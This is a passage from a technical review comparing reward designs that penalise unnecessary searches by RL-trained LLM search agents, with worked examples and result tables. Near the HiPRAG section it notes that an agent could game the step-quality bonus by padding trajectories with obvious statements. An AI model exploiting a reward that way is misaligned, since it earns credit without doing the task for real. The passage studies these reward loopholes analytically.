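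The clearest cases of agents that avoided searching entirely occurred in training without a penalty. One was in *MultiAgent-OPD*, and the other was an agent that Jin, Yoon and colleagues trained with a search engine that returned random passages. That agent was right to stop searching, but the same process could do harm if a search engine worked badly early in training and the agent stopped using it before the engine improved.

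A penalized agent usually still searches, but it stops one search too soon or skips searching on some questions that look familiar. This is harder to notice than an agent that stops searching altogether. OTC's 3-billion-parameter PPO agent searched on nearly every question, so it would pass a test of whether it searches at all, and its average accuracy over these five datasets fell by only 2.2 points. The problem shows up in its search counts, which are practically the same for single-fact questions as for multi-hop ones.

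### What separates the good results from the bad

How many unnecessary searches an agent makes before the penalty is one of the better predictors of whether the penalty will hurt its accuracy. The agent that OTC's 7-billion-parameter PPO agent replaced averaged over three searches on simple questions, and OTC's agent could drop two of them without losing any it needed. The 3-billion-parameter agent had less than one search to spare on average, and it lost accuracy when it searched less. But the smaller GRPO agent had even less to spare on Natural Questions and still became more accurate, so unnecessary searches don't explain every result.

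Wang and colleagues emphasise model size instead, because their method saved more searches with the larger model. In their PPO results, the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of wasted searches, since the larger Search-R1 agent also searched about twice as much as the smaller one. With GRPO, only the larger model searched too little on 2WikiMultiHopQA. A model that knows more can skip searches more safely on average, but training also rewards its skipped searches more often, which can encourage it to skip searches it needs.

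The form of the penalty matters too. Tang and colleagues' fixed penalty ended in a collapse, and Wang and colleagues abandoned the additive version of OTC because it was unstable. The multiplicative version delayed the collapse of GRPO training, but several of the agents trained with multiplicative penalties still lost accuracy. The bonus in R1-Searcher++ did no visible harm, perhaps because it disappears when every attempt at a question uses the same number of searches.

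The nominal strength of a penalty does not reliably predict its effect on accuracy. Yan and colleagues reduced the reward for a correct answer by only a tenth, and accuracy was lower on all five benchmarks. OTC-PPO reduces the reward by 29% for two searches, but its larger agent lost almost no accuracy. One possible reason is that Yan and colleagues used GRPO, which magnifies small differences in reward when every attempt in a group is correct, whereas PPO does not. Testing this explanation would require training the same model with the same penalty under both algorithms. The OTC results can't test it because the two versions of OTC also use different rewards.

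Whether the penalties hurt accuracy depended on how difficult the questions were. On LiveVQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, agents lost accuracy while saving relatively few searches, because the model knew few of the answers or needed several facts at once. But on TriviaQA, OTC's larger GRPO agent cut its searches by three quarters and its accuracy improved, so a developer who tested only on that dataset would have seen no harm from the penalty.

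## Penalising only the searches a question did not need

How many searches an agent can safely drop depends on the question. Sun and colleagues tested their 14-billion-parameter model with a fixed number of searches, from zero to four. It needed about one on Natural Questions and up to three on Bamboogle, where a fourth lowered accuracy.

The best depth also varied with the model. On Bamboogle, a 3-billion-parameter model kept improving up to the last depth tested, a 7-billion-parameter model peaked at two searches, and a 14-billion-parameter model peaked at three. The best depth therefore did not fall steadily as model size increased, but Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so a few answers could move a peak.

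*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* reports a similar curve for trained agents that chose their own number of searches. On four multi-hop benchmarks, accuracy was highest for attempts with two searches. Agents tend to search more on harder questions, so part of the decline after two searches reflects the difficulty of the questions, and the paper treats the curve as descriptive. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the same questions at every depth.

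A fixed penalty per search ignores how many searches each question needs. The alternative is to estimate the minimum number of searches the current model needs for each question, and to penalise only searches beyond that number. Developers rarely know the true minimum, so they estimate it from the agent's own attempts during training. If the estimate is right, the agent loses no reward for necessary searches. If it is too high, some unnecessary searches go unpenalised, and if it is too low, the agent is still penalised for some necessary ones.

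The perfume question is a convenient test because a good estimate of the searches it needs is two, one to identify the singer and one to find her birthplace.

### The fewest searches in a correct attempt

OTC-GRPO, the version of OTC that Wang and colleagues built for GRPO, sets its target at the fewest searches made by any correct attempt in a group. It keeps this target between passes through the training data and lowers it whenever a later correct attempt needs fewer searches. Wang and colleagues found that training was more stable this way than when they estimated the target anew for each group. OTC-PPO has no such target because PPO samples only one attempt per question at each step, and tracking a minimum with PPO required much longer training.

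If an attempt makes $m$ searches and the recorded minimum is $n$, the reward is

$$r = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ correct}] \cdot \begin{cases} \sin\!\left(\dfrac{m\pi}{m+n}\right) & \text{if } n > 0 \\[2ex] \cos\!\left(\dfrac{m\pi}{2m+c}\right) & \text{if } n = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the maximum number of searches, here four. Wang and colleagues write the sine in two steps, which simplify to this form. When $m$ equals $n$, the angle is a right angle and the reward is 1. The table gives the value of the formula for a correct answer.

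| Searches made | Minimum of 2 | Minimum of 1 | Minimum of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

With a minimum of two, the agent keeps its full reward for the two searches the perfume question needs and loses only 0.05 for the third. Under OTC-PPO, the two necessary searches alone would lower the reward by 0.29.

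When only correct answers earn reward, the formula never penalises a correct answer for searching too little. A wrong answer earns 0 however many searches it took. If a correct attempt uses fewer than $n$ searches, its search count becomes the new minimum, so it earns 1. For the perfume question, with a minimum of two, the formula would give a correct answer 0.87 after one search and 0 after none, but these values never apply because either answer would lower the minimum.

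This side of the formula would take effect if a format reward were added. Suppose the format reward is 0.2 and the recorded minimum is two searches. A wrong but well-formatted answer would then earn 0 with no search, 0.17 with one and 0.20 with two. In a group of wrong attempts, GRPO would reinforce searching twice over not searching at all. The reverse happens when OTC-PPO's factor multiplies a format reward. This works only if the agent has answered the question correctly before, because otherwise there is no recorded minimum.

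### How a lucky guess lowers the minimum

A single lucky guess at the perfume question permanently lowers the minimum, which removes the protection for necessary searches. After that, a correct answer that uses the two searches the agent normally needs earns 0.71 instead of 1, the same as under OTC-PPO.

Such guesses can distort the estimate even if they are rare. If the agent is right 10% of the time from memory, the chance of at least one correct guess in ten attempts without a search is 65%. Sampling more attempts helps to find efficient solutions, but it also produces more lucky guesses. The estimate can also be too high. If every correct attempt includes an unnecessary third search, the recorded minimum is three, so the penalty does not discourage that search.

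A short correct attempt is better evidence that the model can manage without the tool in arithmetic than in a question about someone's birthplace, because a long calculation is hard to get right by luck, while a birthplace can be guessed without comparable reasoning. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) describes training on mathematics with groups of 32 attempts, chosen to come closer to correct answers with minimal tool use. Each tool call reduced the reward for a correct answer by 0.05. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 6.83 calls to 2.77 without losing accuracy.

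In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) criticise OTC's minimum because it changes with the policy. As attempts get shorter, the minimum can fall, and the agent then has to search even less to earn the full reward. They retrained OTC on Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, with web search, page retrieval, a code interpreter and a file reader. The 27-billion-parameter agent's tool calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after step 300. In a second run of 1,000 steps, it again stopped calling tools, and its success rate on the training questions fell. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter agents did not collapse.

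A falling target could explain the collapse, but the collapse does not prove that explanation. Ye and colleagues trained an agent of the same size at the same learning rate, and it kept calling tools. They fixed its budget for each question before training, but they also gave it credit for gathering evidence and included a successful trajectory from the training data in every group. Any of these could have prevented a collapse.

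Their smaller OTC agents show a less dramatic loss. On GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model made 8.27 calls per question. OTC halved this, and accuracy stayed at about 28%. On multi-hop questions the same agent had less to spare:

| Benchmark | Untrained model | After OTC training |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 66.0% (3.09 calls) | 52.0% (1.51 calls) |
| HotpotQA | 45.2% (2.89 calls) | 30.6% (0.77 calls) |
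| MuSiQue | 21.4% (6.22 calls) | 15.6% (1.11 calls) |

The agent averaged 0.77 calls on HotpotQA, so it answered at least 23% of these multi-hop questions without using any tool. Ye and colleagues had trained it on tasks whose example solutions took at least seven calls, so it may have learned to cut calls on tasks where many were unnecessary and then done the same on HotpotQA.

### Keeping the minimum with a steeper penalty

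Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, also record the fewest searches that have produced a correct answer to each question during training. They count an answer as correct if its F1 score is at least 0.8. For a well-formatted attempt, the reward is

$$r = 0.5\,\text{F1} + 0.5 \times \begin{cases} e^{-0.75\,\max(0,\,m-n)} & \text{if } \text{F1} \ge 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

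and an attempt with a format error gets −1. The exponential stays at 1 until the agent exceeds the minimum and then falls quickly. On the perfume question, with a minimum of two, a fully correct answer earns 1 after two searches and 0.74 after three. The third search therefore costs about five times as much as under OTC-GRPO. A fully correct answer never earns less than 0.5, while a wrong one earns less than 0.4, so failing cheaply is never better than succeeding expensively.

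The recorded minimum has the same weakness as OTC's, and long training makes it worse. Lan and colleagues sampled 12 attempts at each question in each of 10 passes through the data, or 120 attempts per question. If an agent answered without searching in a fifth of those attempts, and 5% of those guesses were right, the minimum would have a 71% chance of falling to zero by the end. Repeated practice may also teach the model the answers to its training questions. The minimum for those questions would then be right, but it would be a poor measure of how much the agent has to search on new ones.

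To counter the pull towards fewer searches, Lan and colleagues add what they call experiential memory. Every five steps, a language model compares attempts with high and low rewards and writes advice, which goes into the agent's prompt together with one successful attempt. At step 50, the advice was to search for specific details after identifying the key subjects, which on the perfume question would mean looking up the birthplace after finding the singer. By step 300, the advice was to use as few calls as possible. The trained agent no longer needs the advice to answer questions.

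On four datasets, LightSearcher's 7-billion-parameter agent made 39.6% fewer searches than ReSearch, an agent trained without a search penalty. It was more accurate than ReSearch on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and slightly less accurate on Natural Questions and MuSiQue. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four, it searched less on questions it got wrong (1.26 searches on average) than on those it got right (1.34), whereas ReSearch searched more on those it got wrong (2.39 versus 2.23). Lan and colleagues suggest that their agent cuts back on excessive searching when questions are too hard for it. But 1.26 searches is low for questions that combine at least two facts, so it is at least as likely that the agent searched too little.

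### Comparing attempts with and without a search engine

SAAS tests directly whether the model can do without searching. For every training question, Tang and colleagues sample four attempts with the search engine disabled and four with it enabled. They then sort the question into one of three classes:

| Class | Attempts without search | Attempts with search | Penalty on a fully correct answer |
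|---|---|---|---|
| No search needed | at least 2 of 4 correct | any result | 0.05 for every search |
| Search needed | none correct | at least 1 correct | 0.05 for every search beyond the minimum |
| Undetermined | any other result | any other result | none |

The minimum is the fewest searches in any correct attempt from the search-enabled group. The rest of the reward is the answer's F1 score, and the penalty applies only when that score is 1. Tang and colleagues calculate GRPO's advantages separately for the two groups, so an attempt that could not search is never compared with one that could.

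If all four search-disabled attempts at the perfume question fail and the best search-enabled attempt uses two searches, the first two searches carry no penalty and a third carries a penalty of 0.05. A single lucky guess in the search-disabled group makes the question undetermined, which removes the penalty. The penalty applies to every search only if at least two of the four guesses are correct. An agent that guesses right 10% of the time would meet that threshold in about 5% of groups, compared with 34% if one correct guess were enough.

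SAAS also makes new estimates for each update, so a fluke affects that update and not the rest of training. Its estimate of how many searches a question needs can still be too low. A search-enabled attempt may guess correctly without searching, which sets the minimum to zero for that group. A question that the model answers correctly from memory half the time also has a 69% chance of being classed as needing no search, even if searching would make the answer much more reliable.

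Tang and colleagues tested thresholds of one, two, three and four correct attempts on a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was highest at two, at 45.8%, and fell to 43.1% at one, which is consistent with lucky guesses causing under-search. But it also fell to 43.7% at three and 43.0% at four, where the classification should protect searching better. They attribute the drops at three and four to less stable estimates. Those drops could also be ordinary variation between training runs, in which case the drop at one is only weak evidence that lucky guesses cause under-search.

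The questions must be reclassified as the model changes during training. When Tang and colleagues classified them only once, with the untrained model, and used those classes throughout training, accuracy was 42.8%.

They first train the agent on answer quality alone and add the penalty only when accuracy on a validation set stops improving. In the 3-billion-parameter run, the average number of searches then dropped from about 2.0 to below 1.0, while the F1 score dipped slightly and recovered to a stable level. The fixed penalty that Tang and colleagues tested earlier had ended in a collapse.

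The next table compares the 7-billion-parameter SAAS agent with one trained on the outcome reward alone and with two agents from other groups, HiPRAG and StepSearch. StepSearch was trained with a reward for the new information each search brings. The figures are accuracy, with searches per question in brackets.

| Dataset | Outcome only | SAAS | HiPRAG | StepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73.9% (2.26) | 74.0% (0.56) | 74.0% (2.04) | 67.8% (1.28) |
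| PopQA | 48.0% (2.40) | 47.4% (1.01) | 46.8% (2.03) | 43.6% (1.17) |
| Natural Questions | 48.3% (2.32) | 47.8% (0.74) | 56.0% (1.96) | 47.7% (1.17) |
| HotpotQA | 57.6% (3.02) | 53.6% (0.96) | 57.3% (2.16) | 53.2% (1.80) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49.2% (3.86) | 45.9% (1.18) | 43.5% (2.39) | 45.1% (2.27) |
| MuSiQue | 25.3% (3.63) | 22.6% (1.30) | 23.8% (2.55) | 26.2% (2.27) |
| Bamboogle | 48.8% (3.10) | 49.6% (1.02) | 47.2% (2.23) | 49.6% (1.84) |
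| Average | 50.2% (2.94) | 48.7% (0.97) | 49.8% (2.19) | 47.6% (1.69) |

SAAS makes fewer than half as many searches as HiPRAG and is 1.1 points less accurate on average. The outcome-only agent is a better baseline for judging the penalty because it uses the same model and scoring as SAAS. SAAS made two thirds fewer searches than that agent and was 1.5 points less accurate.

Most of that average loss came from multi-hop questions. SAAS lost at most 0.6 points on the three datasets that mostly ask for a single fact, but between 2.7 and 4.0 on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Bamboogle was the exception among the multi-hop datasets, but its gain of 0.8 points amounts to one question. Under-search should produce this pattern, which appeared even though the reward does not penalise the searches that a multi-hop question needs.

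The agent also had not learned exactly which questions it could answer from memory. It lost accuracy on multi-hop questions, yet still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could have answered without searching, compared with 100% for the outcome-only agent.

Scores fell less for the other two models that Tang and colleagues trained. A 3-billion-parameter agent fell from 46.5% to 45.8% with half the searches, and one based on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 53.6% to 52.8% with 43% fewer. The Qwen3 agent lost 3.5 points on HotpotQA but gained 3.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so its score did not fall on every multi-hop benchmark.

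### Asking for an answer after every search

AutoSearch estimates the minimum inside each attempt. After every search, Sun and colleagues have the current model answer the question from what the attempt has found so far. The first search after which this intermediate answer matches the reference exactly is the minimum for that attempt, $t_c$. Each search then receives its own reward:

- $0.4/t_c - 0.05$ for each search up to and including $t_c$
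- −0.1 for each search after $t_c$
- +0.025 for each search if no intermediate answer was ever correct

On the perfume question, the first search only identifies the singer, so the intermediate answer is still wrong. After the second search, it is right. These two searches earn 0.15 each, and a third loses 0.1. An agent that stops after one search and guesses wrongly gets 0.025 and misses the much larger reward for a correct final answer.

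AutoSearch gives a small bonus for searches in failed attempts, while the other three methods give a failing agent no incentive to keep searching. Sun and colleagues also add a search quality reward, equal to the improvement in the intermediate answer's F1 score over the best earlier one. A search that brings the agent closer to the answer therefore earns a reward even if the answer is still incomplete.

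All of these rewards go to searches, so an attempt that answers correctly from memory earns none of them. Because the method cannot detect when a question needs no search, the trained agents averaged between 1.03 and 1.09 searches on the three single-fact datasets, whereas the SAAS agent averaged 0.56 on TriviaQA. AutoSearch therefore saves fewer searches on easy questions than it could, but it is also unlikely to teach an agent never to search.

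Averaged over six datasets, the 7-billion-parameter AutoSearch agent answered 48.0% of questions correctly with 1.27 searches per question, while the best Search-R1 agent of that size answered 46.8% correctly with 2.36. AutoSearch gained most on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it used half as many searches as Search-R1 and scored 43.6% to Search-R1's 38.7%. It scored one percentage point lower than Search-R1 on HotpotQA. Sun and colleagues did not test AutoSearch on MuSiQue, where SAAS and LightSearcher both lost accuracy. Because Tang and colleagues mark answers differently, the results do not show whether AutoSearch or SAAS is more accurate.

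The intermediate answers increase the compute needed for training, since the model has to write one after every search. A later method, *CRISP* (2026), uses a separate recogniser to mark the critical steps in successful attempts, and bases the efficiency reward on those steps. Failed attempts receive no efficiency reward.

### One question under four rewards

The table shows how much reward a correct answer to the perfume question loses under each method. The first two columns assume that the method correctly estimated the minimum as two searches. The last column assumes that another attempt guessed the answer without searching. For SAAS, that attempt belongs to the search-disabled group.

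| Method | Lost after 3 searches | Lost after 4 searches | Lost after 2 searches, following a lucky guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTC-GRPO | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| LightSearcher | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| SAAS | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| AutoSearch | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |

A lucky guess distorts the methods with a permanent minimum, but under AutoSearch it can affect only the attempt in which it occurs. If the model happens to recall the birthplace after the first search, that attempt's minimum is one and its second search incurs a 0.1 penalty, but other attempts keep their own minimums.

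AutoSearch also allows for bad luck, because it estimates the minimum number of searches within each attempt. If the first query returns useless passages, the agent may need three searches to find the birthplace. OTC-GRPO, LightSearcher and SAAS would all compare this attempt with a luckier one that needed only two, and penalise the third search. AutoSearch counts all three as necessary and gives them a combined reward of 0.25, compared with 0.30 for an attempt that found the answer in two.

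Even the small losses can matter under GRPO, which magnifies them when every attempt in a group is correct. This is harmless if the penalised search was unnecessary, but if the estimate is too low, GRPO also magnifies that error.

### Why sparing the needed searches is not enough

Three of the four methods combine the estimate with something else that supports searching. In tests without that addition, the agent searched less and became less accurate in all three cases.

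Lan and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA separate the penalty from the advice and examples in the prompt:

| Training | F1 score | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 51.3 | 2.16 |
| With the penalty only | 49.3 | 1.03 |
| With advice and examples only | 54.5 | 2.06 |
| With the penalty, advice and examples | 54.1 | 1.62 |

The penalty alone halved the number of searches and lowered the F1 score by 2 points. The share of answers that a language model graded as correct fell more, from 63.1% to 58.1%. With advice and examples in the prompt, the penalty cut searches by only a fifth but lowered F1 by just 0.4 points. Lan and colleagues describe the agent without the advice as overly conservative, failing to retrieve information it needed.

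Delaying the penalty was the crucial addition in SAAS. A 3-billion-parameter agent penalised from the start of training scored 40.9% with 0.95 searches, compared with 45.8% and 1.13 searches when the penalty came later. Making 0.18 fewer searches seems too small a change to explain the whole 4.9-point drop. The agent may also have become worse at searching, because it had an incentive to cut searches before it had learned to write good queries and use the results.

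AutoSearch depended on its search quality reward. Without it, a 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 1.25 searches on Bamboogle, down from 1.83. Its F1 score dropped by 7.3 points on HotpotQA but by only 1.8 on Natural Questions, where one search is usually enough.

Two things could explain why agents under-search even when the reward exempts necessary searches. The estimate of necessary searches may be too low, for the reasons above. Even an accurate estimate applies only to training questions. On a new question the agent has to judge for itself whether it needs another search, and it may stop early if most of its training updates discouraged further searching. None of these experiments separates the two explanations.

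However, penalising excess searches need not reduce accuracy. Sun and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter agent with the quality reward but without the efficiency reward. It averaged 3.28 searches and 43.3% accuracy, and it searched more than three times even on single-fact questions. Adding the efficiency reward reduced the average to 1.36 searches, with 44.3% accuracy. Like OTC's larger PPO agent, this agent had unnecessary searches to cut, about two per question, but here the reward for better intermediate answers also encouraged it to keep the useful ones.

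## Rewarding the right decision to search or not

All four of these methods compare the number of searches with an estimated minimum. Other developers judge whether the agent searched when it didn't know the answer and relied on memory when it did. Many of them use process rewards, which score individual steps or decisions in a trajectory. These rewards can discourage searching too little as directly as searching too much, but only if the developer can tell which decisions were right.

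### Labelling each question in advance

Yan and colleagues label every question before training begins: tool-required if the untrained model fails all eight attempts without tools, and tool-free otherwise. The reward is then

$$r = 0.7\cdot\mathbb{1}[y \text{ correct}] + 0.2\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{decision matches label}] + 0.1\cdot\text{format}$$

The decision matches if the agent used a tool at least once on a tool-required question, or not at all on a tool-free one.

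On a tool-required question, a wrong answer earns 0.3 after a search and 0.1 without one. If all five attempts in a GRPO group are wrong and only one skipped the search, that attempt gets an advantage of −2 and the others get 0.5. An additive search penalty would instead favor the attempt that skipped the search. Yan and colleagues reward the decision whether or not the answer is correct because the agent trains with a local copy of Wikipedia and stored image-search results, which cannot answer many of the questions. They want it to learn to search anyway. But the reward doesn't depend on what the agent searches for. On the perfume question, an agent that looks up something irrelevant and then guesses gets the same 0.2 for searching as one that makes both of the searches it needs.

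The labels also count lucky guesses as knowledge, since one correct answer in eight attempts makes a question tool-free. The harm is limited, because searching on a tool-free question still earns more reward if it raises accuracy by more than 29 points (0.2 divided by 0.7). For smaller gains, the agent earns more by not searching. If it is right 60% of the time from memory and 80% after searching, answering from memory earns 0.62 on average and searching earns 0.56, before the format reward. The agent was more accurate than the released MMSearch-R1 agent on all five benchmarks, by 3.3 to 11.3 points, although the two agents also trained on different questions.

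Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent*, use similar labels only to choose the training questions. They call a question easy if the model answers it correctly at least once in several attempts without search, and hard otherwise, and they train their agent, IKEA, on equal numbers of both. The reward doesn't depend on the label. With $m$ searches, at most three, a well-formatted attempt earns

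$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.6\,(1 - m/3) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0.05 & \text{if it is wrong and } m > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong and } m = 0 \end{cases}$$

and a format error earns −1. A correct answer therefore loses 0.2 for every search, much as it would under a search-count penalty. The difference is the 0.05 for a wrong answer after a search. Huang and colleagues reason that a wrong answer is a sign that the agent lacked the knowledge, so it should at least have looked. They keep the bonus small so that the agent does not search excessively.

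The bonus barely changes the average reward, but GRPO magnifies it when every attempt in a group is wrong. If four of five such attempts searched, each would get an advantage of 0.5 and the one that didn't search would get −2, the same as with Yan and colleagues' larger reward.

Huang and colleagues tested the parts of their method on a 3-billion-parameter model. The table averages their results over four datasets, with searches per question in brackets. Two of the published scores, 0.21 and 0.35, are probably fractions printed among percentages, so the table treats them as 21% and 35%.

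| Training | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward, mixed questions | 70.4% (1.05) | 26.5% (1.10) |
| Without the 0.05 for searching | 65.7% (0.56) | 25.8% (0.97) |
| Reward for correctness only | 67.7% (1.77) | 29.4% (1.94) |
| Full reward, easy questions only | 66.6% (0.27) | 19.9% (0.72) |
| Full reward, hard questions only | 63.0% (1.41) | 29.4% (1.47) |

Without the 0.05, the agent searched about half as often on easy questions, and its accuracy on them fell by nearly five points. Many of these questions needed a search. On the easy part of Natural Questions, the untrained model is right 36% of the time from memory and 60% after a single retrieval.

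The mix of training questions mattered at least as much. An agent trained only on easy questions learned not to search, kept that habit on hard questions, and answered 19.9% of them correctly.

The full reward cut searches by more than 40% compared with a reward for correctness only, and overall accuracy barely changed because gains on easy questions offset losses on hard ones. The largest losses were on hard multi-hop questions. On those from HotpotQA, searches per question fell from 2.12 to 1.13 and accuracy fell from 25.6% to 20.1%. The 0.05 reward could not prevent this, since a failed attempt earns it whether the agent searched once or three times.

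The 3-billion-parameter agent also searched about once per question, whether the question was easy or hard, so it had hardly learned which questions it could answer without searching. The 7-billion-parameter agent did better, averaging 0.67 searches on easy questions and 1.14 on hard ones. It answered 50.1% of all questions correctly, compared with 45.0% for a Search-R1 agent that searched twice as much.

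SEM (Sha, Cui and Wang, 2025) assigns the labels by dataset. According to the summary *RL for Search Efficient LLMs*, it treats questions from MuSiQue as unknown and questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, as known. The reward penalises unnecessary searches and favours correct answers reached without searching, or with an efficient search when one was needed. Labelling by dataset avoids the trial attempts, but some labels will be wrong because a model can fail an MMLU question or know the answer to a MuSiQue question. The agent might also learn to search whenever a question lacks multiple-choice options, whether or not it knows the answer.

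### Using the model's confidence

β-GRPO, the training method proposed in *Search Wisely*, needs no labels. It takes the probability that the model assigned to each token of a search query and uses the lowest as its confidence in that search. A trajectory earns the reward only if the answer is correct and its searches exceed a confidence threshold. A query whose least likely token had a probability of 0.3 would fail a threshold of 0.5, for instance, even if it led to the right answer.

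*Search Wisely* reports that a 3-billion-parameter agent trained this way scored 4% higher on average than strong baselines, with 1.21% fewer over-searches and 7.33% fewer under-searches. The gain was smaller when Wu and colleagues retrained β-GRPO and Search-R1 in the output format of their own method, HiPRAG, with β-GRPO scoring 62.1% and Search-R1 61.2%.

The probability of a query's wording doesn't show whether the search is necessary. In the perfume example, the model might be quite sure how to phrase an unnecessary query about McComb's location, yet torn between two equally good ways of asking who is behind the perfume. If it is certain that the singer is Beyoncé, it may write no query about her, and then there is nothing to test against the threshold.

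Huang and colleagues' results with FLARE, an earlier method, illustrate this problem. FLARE retrieves documents when the model's next sentence contains a token the model gave a low probability. On hard questions from PopQA, a dataset that includes many obscure subjects, FLARE retrieved only about once every two questions and answered 4.5% correctly, while retrieving once for every question led to 31.6% correct answers. The model had not been trained to search, so its confidence may have been a worse guide to when to search than a β-GRPO agent's.

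### Judging every step

HiPRAG judges each decision inside the trajectory. This is difficult with Search-R1's output, where one block of reasoning can sum up the last search, recall a fact and plan the next query. HiPRAG therefore has the agent write separate steps, each with its own reasoning and conclusion. A search step also contains a query and the results. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the agent looks up the latest PlayStation, recalls in a separate step that AMD makes the graphics chip, and then searches for AMD's chief executive. A program can find the recalled fact without using a language model. After training, 96.3% of trajectories followed the format.

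The two tests behind HiPRAG's over-search and under-search rates then run during training. A search step fails if the current model could have answered its own query, and a step without a search fails if a verifier model finds an error in it. The reward is

$$r = 0.8\,A + 0.2\,F + 0.4\,A F\,\frac{N_{\text{good}}}{N}$$

where $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and $F$ is 1 for correct format, and both are otherwise 0. $N$ is the number of steps and $N_{\text{good}}$ the number that pass their test. The bonus in the last term disappears unless both the answer and the format are correct, so an agent can't earn it with a tidy trajectory that ends in a wrong answer.

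Suppose, for the perfume question, that the model cannot name the singer or her birthplace unaided but knows that McComb is in Mississippi. Its possible trajectories would earn:

| Trajectory | Steps that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for the singer and her birthplace | 2 of 2 | 1.40 |
| Makes both searches, then looks up where McComb is | 2 of 3 | 1.27 |
| Searches for the singer, then guesses a wrong birthplace | 1 of 2 | 0.20 |
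| Searches for the singer, then guesses the right birthplace | 2 of 2 | 1.40 |

The two necessary searches don't lower the reward, but the third lowers it by 0.13. A lucky guess at the birthplace earns the same reward as looking it up, so the agent has no incentive to prefer guessing.

An agent whose every search fails the test still earns 1.0 of a possible 1.4 for a correct answer. This 29% loss is the same as OTC-PPO imposes for any two searches. But under HiPRAG, the agent loses that much only if it could have answered all its own queries without searching, in which case its memory is probably reliable.

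The next table compares the three rewards on a question that requires a search. It assumes that the format is correct, that the agent searches once under IKEA, and that a correct answer under HiPRAG has no failed steps.

| Reward | Correct after searching | Correct from memory | Wrong after searching | Wrong from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| IKEA | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.05 | 0 |
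| HiPRAG | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

HiPRAG gives all well-formatted wrong answers the same reward, so a group of such answers doesn't teach the agent to search either less or more.

An agent could also raise its share of good steps by padding the trajectory with obvious truths. Adding five would raise the reward for the trajectory with the third search from 1.27 to 1.35. The over-search test also ignores whether a query is relevant. Wu and colleagues describe an agent, trained without the bonus, that had to find the birthplace of the performer of "Slow Down (Lacy J. Dalton Song)". It overlooked the name in brackets, investigated three other artists with a song of that title, and answered wrongly after five steps. The test classed its search for Selena Gomez's birthplace as an over-search because the model could answer that without searching, but an equally irrelevant search about a less famous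 singer could pass. The HiPRAG agent took the performer's name from the question and made one search.

### What HiPRAG achieved

Wu and colleagues trained six pairs of agents, one agent in each pair with the bonus and one without. Each cell gives the average over seven datasets, first without the bonus and then with it.

| Model and algorithm | Accuracy | Over-search rate | Under-search rate |
|---|---|---|---|
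| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, PPO | 56.4% → 64.8% | 7.3% → 6.0% | 57.6% → 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 60.3% → 65.4% | 3.8% → 3.2% | 44.0% → 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, PPO | 59.3% → 64.1% | 6.1% → 4.9% | 47.5% → 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GRPO | 58.5% → 64.4% | 8.4% → 4.1% | 52.1% → 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PPO | 53.3% → 64.5% | 7.6% → 6.2% | 33.9% → 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 61.2% → 67.2% | 5.2% → 2.3% | 43.3% → 32.6% |

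Accuracy rose and both rates fell in all six pairs, which is unusually consistent for this field. The largest gain, 11.2 points, is probably inflated, because the 7-billion-parameter PPO agent without the bonus scored lower than its 3-billion-parameter counterpart, and that run may have gone badly. The other gains lie between 4.8 and 8.4 points.

HiPRAG's 3-billion-parameter PPO agent averaged 1.75 searches per question, compared with 2.45 for Search-R1 trained on the same model. It searched almost exactly once on the single-fact datasets and about 2.5 times on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts. OTC's PPO agent of the same size searched about once on both kinds of question. HiPRAG's agent had learned to stop after one search when that was enough and to keep searching when a question needed more.

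The result depends on the weight of the bonus. The same model scored 59.3% with no bonus, 59.6% with a weight of 0.2, 64.1% with 0.4 and 62.5% with 0.6. Wu and colleagues think that a large bonus encourages short, cautious plans, because an extra step that might correct an error could also lower the share of good steps. The jump between 0.2 and 0.4 is odd if the effect is gradual, and repeated runs would show how much of it is due to chance. Independent tests of HiPRAG have given conflicting results on whether it beats Search-R1.

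### Training a model to score searches

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, replace the judges with a small model trained to score searches. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, labelled the searches in 10,000 trajectories. A search got a 1 if it was both necessary for progress and well written, and a 0 otherwise. The small model, which has 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these labels from the trajectory up to and including the search results. During the agent's training, the small model's score for each search is added to the reward for the final answer, with a weight of 0.05 for PPO and 0.01 for GRPO.

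Ma and colleagues warn that the obvious way of adding these scores to GRPO teaches the agent to make fewer calls. Errors accumulate along a trajectory, so later searches tend to score lower. Suppose first searches average 0.9 and second searches average 0.6. If GRPO compares them all with the common mean of 0.75, a second search that scores 0.7 gets a negative advantage even though it is above average for a second search. The agent can avoid such penalties by stopping after the first search.

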